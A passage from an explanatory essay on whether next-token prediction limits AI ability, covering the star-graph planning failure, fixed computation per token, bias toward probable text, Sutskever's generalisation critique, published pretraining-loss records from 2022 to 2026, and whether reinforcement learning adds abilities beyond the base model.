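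During training, however, the model doesn't have to produce the whole path by itself. For each prediction, it is given the correct answer up to that point, a method called *teacher forcing*. Given "12, 20", it can predict 2 by finding the link that starts with 20, and then 44 by finding the link that starts with 2. Neither prediction requires using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that took its answers from the questioner.

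The cheat doesn't help with the first step, because two links start at 12 and choosing between them requires the whole backward search. The model could have learned that search one stage at a time by predicting the other tokens, but once the cheat predicts them all, only the first step is left to learn from. A search with one wrong stage predicts that step no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five stages, training would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works, with no sign of getting closer.

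The experiments matched this account. The team trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba (a different kind of network) on up to 200,000 graphs until they made no mistakes on the training examples. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth with five. When the team supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. Training some of them for 500 passes through the data made no difference, so the models probably did not just need more time to grok the task.

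Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the team trained the models to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. Each token then takes a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the second, the team replaced the visible part of the answer with a meaningless symbol, so the models couldn't cheat and had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases this was too hard to learn, but the models succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the path from its end towards its beginning.

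Reversing the path changes neither the architecture nor the information in the text, so the failure comes from how next-token training breaks up the problem, not from what the objective rewards. On a star with five arms, a model that guesses the first step has a loss of 1.61 on that token, while one that does the search has a loss of zero. The best next-token predictor therefore solves the task, but training doesn't find it.

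Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may invent a character's past to explain a quarrel from earlier in the book. A model can learn to write a plausible ending from what came before without learning to plan the quarrel and the past together, so it might produce arbitrary conflicts with forced resolutions. They didn't test this conjecture.

How much this limit matters for ordinary text depends on how often writers state a result before the reasoning that led to it. If the backward search appeared in the text before the path, the model could learn it one link at a time. Much published writing omits these steps, but textbooks, forum discussions and code repositories contain a good deal of them.

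Large models have also learned to follow chains of links without writing out the steps. In September 2026 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported a test in which each lookup depends on the result of the one before. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) GPT-6 Astra was right every time on chains of up to ten lookups, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The result shows that a large model can acquire the kind of search that the small ones failed to learn, although the test wasn't the star-graph task and doesn't show which part of Astra's training was responsible.

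### A fixed amount of computation per token

In the same interview, LeCun also argued that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. People think longer about harder problems, and he regarded a model's inability to do so as a fundamental flaw.

Within a layer, a transformer processes all the tokens of its input at the same time, so it can do an enormous amount of work in parallel. But each layer has to finish before the next can start, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can carry out in sequence, even if it has 92 layers.

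If someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes a long series of rearrangements, a person can easily follow the ball by updating its position after each one. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve all problems of this type at every length if it has to answer immediately.

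A chain of thought avoids this limit. The model writes down where the ball is after the first rearrangement, and that note becomes part of its input, so it needs only one more update to write the next note. Each token still gets the same amount of computation, but a longer chain gets more in total, and each step can build on the last. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can solve every problem like the one with the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the theoretical definition of a reasonable time.

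While that result is about what a transformer could compute with the right weights, Eran Malach's 2023 universality theorem is about what a predictor can learn. Malach showed that even a linear next-token predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training text includes the intermediate steps. A computer changes only a small part of its memory at each step, so a very simple rule is enough to work out the next entry from the full record of the calculation so far. A predictor that has learned this rule can carry out the whole calculation by applying it repeatedly.

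The condition about intermediate steps is hard to meet because a record of a long calculation may contain millions of entries, and people seldom write down every step of their thinking. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* notes that the star-graph failure doesn't contradict such theorems, because the training text omits the backward search before the first step. So the theorem rules out one possible limit on next-token prediction, but doesn't guarantee that training on ordinary text will produce any particular ability. Reinforcement learning can supply some of the missing steps by rewarding useful steps that nobody wrote down.

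Written steps make a large difference. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, could not add more than six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly, so extra computation was much more useful in sequence than in parallel. Addition isn't an ideal test of this, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could add pairs of numbers in parallel and then add the results.

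LeCun had expected systems that plan before they answer to look extremely different from autoregressive models. OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024, planned by writing more tokens before its answer. LeCun also criticised generating many candidate answers and picking the best, which he called "incredibly wasteful" compared with gradually improving a single answer in an internal space of ideas. He may well be right about the waste, but developers can pay for more computation, so inefficiency alone doesn't limit what the method can achieve.

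The amount a model can do without writing anything has also grown. The September 2026 tests compared the accuracy of two OpenAI models when they had to answer immediately:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

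The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen fit the theory, since solving those puzzles usually takes long chains of deductions. Converting the results into a time horizon is harder. A direct fit gives 2.5 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but that is because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the tests. When the testers added ten imaginary tests with much longer problems and assumed the model would fail them all, the figure fell to 19 minutes. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

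Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. The numbers had nothing to do with the problem, but the extra tokens give each layer more places to store and combine intermediate results. They don't add any layers, so they can't replace a written chain of reasoning for problems that need many dependent steps.

### Probable answers come more easily

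Training on text can leave traces in how a model performs other tasks, which R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues called "embers of autoregression" in a 2023 paper. They predicted that a language model would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where how common the text is should make no difference.

One of those tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message says, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 was also much better at counting a list of 30 letters (97% correct) than a list of 29 (17%), presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

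Bayes' rule explains why this happens. Suppose a model decodes a word imperfectly, so that the evidence favours the correct word over a similar one by only 10 to 1, but the similar word is 50 times as common in text. The probability of the correct word is then

10 / (10 + 50) = 17%

If the model decodes more accurately, so that the evidence favours the correct word by a million to 1, that word's probability rises above 99.99%, even though the other word is as common as before. Favouring common text helps a predictor when the evidence is inconclusive. It becomes a handicap only when a task has an exact answer that the model can't compute reliably.

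If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink as models get better at computing answers, but not disappear until they make almost no mistakes. Results for OpenAI's later model o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fit that pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy's group found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did nearly as well on the least probable answers as GPT-4 had done on probable ones, but the gap between probable and improbable answers remained. It also used more tokens on improbable answers in all four tasks where the group varied the answer's probability.

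GPT-5 shows a related effect when the questions, rather than the answers, are unusual. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) had it work out what short programs do when they compare two numbers. Each program came in a standard form and one that went against the usual expectations. GPT-5 used more tokens on the unexpected form but got fewer answers right, and raising its token limit didn't solve the problem. A higher limit didn't help the smaller GPT-5 mini at all.

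These traces are a reason to test models on unfamiliar versions of a task, but they are poor evidence of a fixed limit, because GPT-4 and o1 showed the same bias even though their accuracy was very different.

### Learning from less

Sutskever made a broader criticism in Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His criticism carries some weight because he had argued so strongly that prediction leads to understanding.

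He was puzzled that models did very well on difficult tests while their effect on the economy lagged far behind. A model might fix a bug in a program but introduce a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He thought the gap between test scores and economic effect arose partly because companies design reinforcement learning exercises with the public tests in mind, so test scores improve more than general ability.

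Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect all the existing problems and then generate variations on them.

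The amount of data models need also suggests that some limits come from the learner. A fifteen-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model and knows much less. But Sutskever thinks the fifteen-year-old knows it more deeply and doesn't make the kinds of mistakes models make. A teenager can also learn to drive in about ten hours.

Sutskever accepts that evolution did much of the learning in advance for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these subjects are too recent for us to have evolved knowledge of them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than models do. Part of it may be a value function, researchers' term for an internal sense of how well things are going. A learner driver can tell at once that a turn went badly, whereas basic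 reinforcement learning scores a model only at the end of a task.

Children's sensory experience complicates the comparison of data. LeCun notes that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in sights and sensations that contain far more data than language does. A child has therefore had a great deal of training, though hardly any of it on mathematics, the case Sutskever relies on. LeCun concludes instead that most of what babies learn about the physical world isn't in text. This would be a limit of the data, which training on images and video could raise.

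The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models have done well on tasks with checkable answers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found continuing exponential improvement on some abilities. METR also included tasks that depend more on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

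That is roughly what Sutskever's account would predict. If skill at programming carried over to other work as it does in a good student, the models' rapid progress in code should have brought more progress in judgement. But the models may have improved less at judgement simply because they had less useful training in it. Reinforcement learning needs some way to score an answer, and it is much easier to check a program than the choice of a research direction. People, too, usually need years of experience in a field before they can design a good test for it.

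GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-2 is more direct evidence about learning from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a handful of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Scores rose from 1% to 55% between models, without any written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are permanently unable to learn new rules. But a model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles, and we can't tell from the score how much practice it needed. Sutskever's claim is partly about the amount of practice, and a model could match people on every test while still needing more practice than they do.

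He suggests the problem may be temporary, because he says humans show that better learning is possible. He has ideas about how to achieve it but declined to discuss them in public. His one reservation is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make human learning harder to copy.

### Limits of prediction and limits of a design

A perfect next-token predictor would have none of these limits. It would make no errors that could accumulate, it would choose the right arm of the star, and it would decode improbable messages as well as probable ones, because the cipher determines the answer. So none of the five criticisms limits how capable a next-token predictor could be in principle.

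Overcoming these two limits would require different changes. The limit on computation per token comes from the transformer's fixed number of layers and applies in full only when the model must answer immediately. Compounding error depends on how accurate the model is and whether it can check and revise its work. A developer can improve both without giving up next-token prediction.

The star graph task is the strongest evidence against the objective itself, or at least against using it as the only training signal. The same networks learned the task when trained to predict the tokens in a different order, so the usual order caused the failure. The preference for probable text also comes from the objective, because predicting well requires learning which text is common, but it causes errors only where the model's other calculations are weak.

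Poor generalisation is the hardest limit to trace to a cause. Sutskever blames reinforcement learning for part of it and thinks people learn better than models because of some more basic principle. Replacing next-token prediction with another objective might therefore not fix it.

Work on games gives a clear example of a limit that comes from a predictor's design. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) considers a player who uses a next-token predictor to guess an opponent's moves in a repeated game such as rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who knows the predictor can exploit it. If the predictor can use the whole history of the game, a tiny change to its probabilities can guarantee that, over a long game, the player does about as well on average as by always playing the best single move. If it can look back only a fixed number of moves, in some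 cases no small change gives that guarantee. Both predictors have the same objective and differ only in the length of their memory.

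## What falling loss has brought, 2022 to 2026

If better prediction requires more knowledge of what lies behind the text, models with lower losses should also be able to do more. For years, outsiders could check this only with models that anyone can download, because the leading companies rarely published their losses. OpenAI released its record of losses in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December.

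### Compression and test scores

In the best-known early check, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how many bits per character about 30 models needed to compress web pages, computer code and mathematical papers. They compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, the average score rose in nearly a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect line.

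Counting bits per character made models with different tokenizers comparable. The models differed greatly in size and came from many developers, so the pattern doesn't depend on one company's methods.

The correlation between lower loss and higher test scores doesn't show that better prediction produces ability. A developer who spends more on computing and data usually gets both, and the scores might have risen for reasons that have little to do with the loss. Defenders of prediction would answer that computing and data lower the loss by teaching the model things it also uses to answer the test questions. To decide between these accounts, researchers need cases where loss and ability don't change together.

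Differences in training data make losses harder to compare, because a model's loss on a fixed text depends partly on how much similar text it trained on. If a developer adds a lot of legal writing to the training data, the model's loss on contracts will fall, even if it gets no better at anything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) therefore scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing their losses. They trained small models using combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, better data helped as much as 12 times more computing would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times more. They expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models, which have room to store more.

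### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of the training data. The table adds the perplexity and, in the last column, 1 divided by the perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the actual next tokens.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token |
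|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| When major mathematical results began | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range that Pachocki looks ahead to | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These losses are far below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as the floor for their training text, because code is more repetitive than ordinary writing and follows stricter rules.

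Pachocki thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He writes that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining (the field's name for the prediction stage) as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Much of the argument since then has therefore been about whether loss is a good measure of what a model can do.

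His main caveat is that nobody knows the entropy floor for this code. Near the floor, a small fall in the loss may mean a large gain in ability. The next table uses three invented floors to show how much the floor's value matters.

| If the floor is | Avoidable error removed between 0.91 and 0.76 | Avoidable error removed between 0.76 and 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.55 | 42% | 33% |
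| 0.65 | 58% | 64% |

With a floor of 0.40, the next step would matter less than the last one. With a floor of 0.65, the next step would remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining error, even though the loss would fall by only half as much as in the last one.

Branwen's point that the last gains in prediction are the deepest also applies to code. The earlier code in a file often doesn't determine whether a programmer will name a variable "count" or "total", but whether a loop should stop at the last item or one before it depends on what the program is supposed to do.

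### Seven times faster

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

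The factor of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line also covers less than a year.

Any speed-up is surprising, because the usual scaling formula predicts a slowdown when computing grows by the same factor every year. The avoidable error then shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year, so each fall is smaller than the one before. An avoidable error of 0.40 that shrinks by a quarter each year would fall by 0.10, then 0.075, then 0.056. To speed up, OpenAI must have increased its computing much faster than before, found better data or methods, or done some of each.

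The slow line before 2026 is an average of very uneven progress. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out months apart. Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3.

Some of this shape could come from the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it does, while Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one, and two models predict the whole piece equally well, with a total loss of 900 nats each. The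 old model's loss per token is 0.90 and the new model's is about 0.95. An uncorrected change would therefore make the newer models look worse than they are. This could hide real progress after GPT-4, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Since every model is tested on the same code, an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and has little effect on the differences between them. But a small sample from one company's software might favour particular models, for instance if recent ones were trained on more code of that type.

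In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 downloadable models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting other text. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects only a greater emphasis on code, though the models he tested came from other developers.

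The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, raises a different objection, accepting the fall but finding it unremarkable. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models. Around March 2026 it finished one code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving together. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used the computing capacity that had built up meanwhile. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

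This explanation fits the long flat stretch well. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the fast decline should continue or get steeper. The existing data can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a steep fall in 2026.

Anthropic's record gives gw some support. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the values. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. If Anthropic hadn't stalled, it would have had less catching up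 to do.

### Ability on a different timetable

To compare loss with ability over time, researchers need a measure of ability that covers several years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR has its own version, the METR Capability Index.

Progress in ability also sped up, but not when the fall in loss did. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that several things changed within a few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing for each answer. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside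 tools.

In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the index by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

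OpenAI's models improved fastest on the index while their loss hardly changed, and when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index showed no matching change. The units of ECI and of loss are both somewhat arbitrary, so a difference in scale might explain why the rapid fall in loss had no visible effect on the index. It can't explain why the models improved while their loss stayed almost flat, because changing the units doesn't turn a flat line into a sloping one. Something other than the base models' loss must have produced much of the improvement in 2024 and 2025.

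Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss, and that some models with nearly equal losses have very different scores. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but this forecast doesn't include what later training adds.

He also raises two problems with using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, describes. A developer could change the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how poorly loss can measure ability. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could be brilliant at everything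 else.

On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the other mismatch, the missing acceleration in 2026. Techkoll reports their note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. The researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in how well they predict each one. Benchmarks such as those behind ECI don't limit how much a model writes, so better use of long outputs can raise the score while the loss barely changes.

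If that is right, OpenAI's models may have made steady progress on the index for two different reasons. In 2024 and 2025 they would have improved mainly at using long chains of thought, and in 2026 mainly at what they could do with each token.

This hypothesis implies that ability should follow loss more closely when models aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower losses can reliably do more without written reasoning. The September 2026 tests fit this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.5 when both had to answer immediately. That jump is much larger than any in the general indices for 2026.

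GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers more than once. The extra sequential steps would help it answer immediately even if its loss had not fallen, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 supports METR's idea less strongly than the size of the jump suggests.

Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts the ECI scores of downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal losses, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened at a constant loss.

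The other half was associated with falling loss. This is better evidence than a simple correlation between loss and scores, because loss was still related to scores after Ivanov's formula accounted for general progress over time. But larger models tend to have lower losses, so the formula can't show whether better prediction raised the scores or size helped in some other way. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

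### Which ability appears at which loss

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could connect major mathematical results with a loss of about 0.76 because they had already happened. Nobody looking at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 in 2023 could have predicted the loss at which those results would come, or whether new mathematics would come before or after reliable bookkeeping.

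That doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' straight lines or Ivanov's formula, which predict average scores over many tests for models similar to ones already measured. An average can be predictable even if the abilities that go into it aren't, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

Particular abilities are hard to predict from loss for two reasons. First, as Sinha and colleagues showed, a tiny gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference over a long series of steps. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the model never corrects itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the proof 2% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes the proof 37% of the time. Second, loss is an average over all tokens, so improvement on a few of them barely changes it. If one token in 20 decides a step in the proof,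 the improvement from 98% to 99.5% lowers the average loss by less than 0.001. That is about a two-hundredth of the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, and too small to notice on a graph.

The loss also depends only on the probability of the right token, whereas a test score can depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. A model might give the right answer to a question a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 25%, while a later model gives them 40% and 45%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92, but if each model picks its most probable answer, only the earlier one gets the question right. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change, which the loss doesn't show.

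This unpredictability makes loss hard to use as a warning, because a loss limit of 0.70 might come just before a dangerous ability or well after it. It also weakens forecasts of a ceiling. Someone who says that models will never do original science by predicting text would need to know what loss original science requires and whether a model could reach it.

### What a ceiling would look like

The most obvious sign of a ceiling would be a loss that stopped falling. In OpenAI's record, the loss stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 and then fell again, so the flat stretch was not a ceiling. Raschka argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring but had not reached a plateau, and he sees the new figures as confirmation. The loss was still falling at the end of the record, where the unreleased internal model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

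If the loss did level off, the models might have reached the entropy floor. They might instead have run out of useful training text, which Patel and Han think could happen if text written by models turns out to be a poor substitute for more human writing. Or transformers might have reached a limit that a different design could pass. Only the entropy floor would be a limit of the task itself, and a model that reached it would far exceed any programmer's ability.

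Loss could also keep falling while ability stopped rising, if models were only getting better at predicting details that don't matter for anything else. The general indices can't rule this out by themselves, since reinforcement learning could keep raising them. Tests where models answer without writing out their reasoning are more informative, and models with lower losses have clearly done better on them.

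If there were a ceiling at the human level, scores in one subject after another would approach those of the best human experts as the loss fell, and then level off. The mathematical results of 2026 don't fit that pattern, because the models proved things that no expert had managed to prove. But those models were also trained extensively after the prediction stage, so their success doesn't show what prediction alone would achieve.

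The published data show no ceiling, but they are not well suited to finding one. They plot loss against time, and a company can stall for years because of engineering problems or a chip shortage. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing used to train each model. If ten times the computing stopped lowering the loss on that graph, it would be much harder to blame the stall on a failed training run.

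## How much of today's ability comes from prediction?

The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 began as text predictors, but developers then trained them with reinforcement learning, let them write long chains of thought and gave them tools such as proof checkers.

Researchers disagree about whether post-training only draws out abilities the base model already had or also adds new ones. Pachocki, who writes of "harnessing" a predictor's intelligence, and Raschka both lean toward the first view. If that view is right, the new theorems are evidence of how much a model can learn from prediction. But if post-training adds abilities, a pure predictor might be capable of much less.

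### Equal loss, unequal scores

Post-training clearly makes a large difference to how well models perform. In December 2026 Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on a general capability index, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies as Anthropic's internal one. oaoage lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
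| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Ivanov cites an estimate that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's public index. If the two scales are comparable, the gap equals more than a year of progress. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

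Better prediction also made a difference. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's training in reasoning, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But o3 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and GPT-4o's base model might already have been able to do every step.

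The gap in scores therefore fits both views. To choose between them, researchers need to know what a base model could do before reinforcement learning, which they have tested on smaller models that anyone can download.

### Many attempts at the same problem

These experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each final answer. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reward. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a million, that chance falls to 0.0016%, and the model will almost never have a correct solution to learn from.

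This gives some reason to expect reinforcement learning to strengthen abilities a model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also adds new ones by measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

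| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does about four times as well. With a hundred attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, which had 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. Two of the strongest trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models and still fell behind with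 more attempts. Tests of programming and questions about pictures gave similar results.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. Of 25 such problems from a set of school problems, the base model had written at least one sound solution to 24, and the trained model to 23. On AIME, the base model had done so for five of the six problems that the team could judge, and the trained model for four. Six problems is a very small sample, but luck is less of a concern in the programming results, because a program can hardly pass a whole set of tests by guessing.

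The team also found that the base models already assigned a high probability to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning methods can achieve, and that these methods often narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

That conclusion is about which solutions a model can produce, and pass@k relies on a checker to find the right one. Someone with 1,024 candidate answers and no way to check them hasn't solved the problem. Raising the success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 90% is therefore a large practical gain, even if the model could already produce the solution.

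The experiments were also small by the standards of leading companies. The main mathematics models trained on two collections of problems, while 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or agents that act over many turns might produce new kinds of reasoning.

Distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems that models could solve. It usually works by next-token prediction, so prediction added abilities that reinforcement learning had not. By learning to predict a stronger model's text, a model can learn things it would probably never have found by trial and error.

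### Better answers from the same weights

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's more probable solutions even more probable, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α, so that probable answers became more probable relative to the rest.

This is different from lowering the temperature, which changes the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first beginning leads to one complete solution, which has a probability of 40%. The second leads to three, with 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the computer squares the probabilities of the beginnings, 40% and 60%, so it picks the first with a probability of

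0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 31%

Karan and Du's method with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the complete solutions instead. The first beginning then has a probability of

0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.28 = 57%

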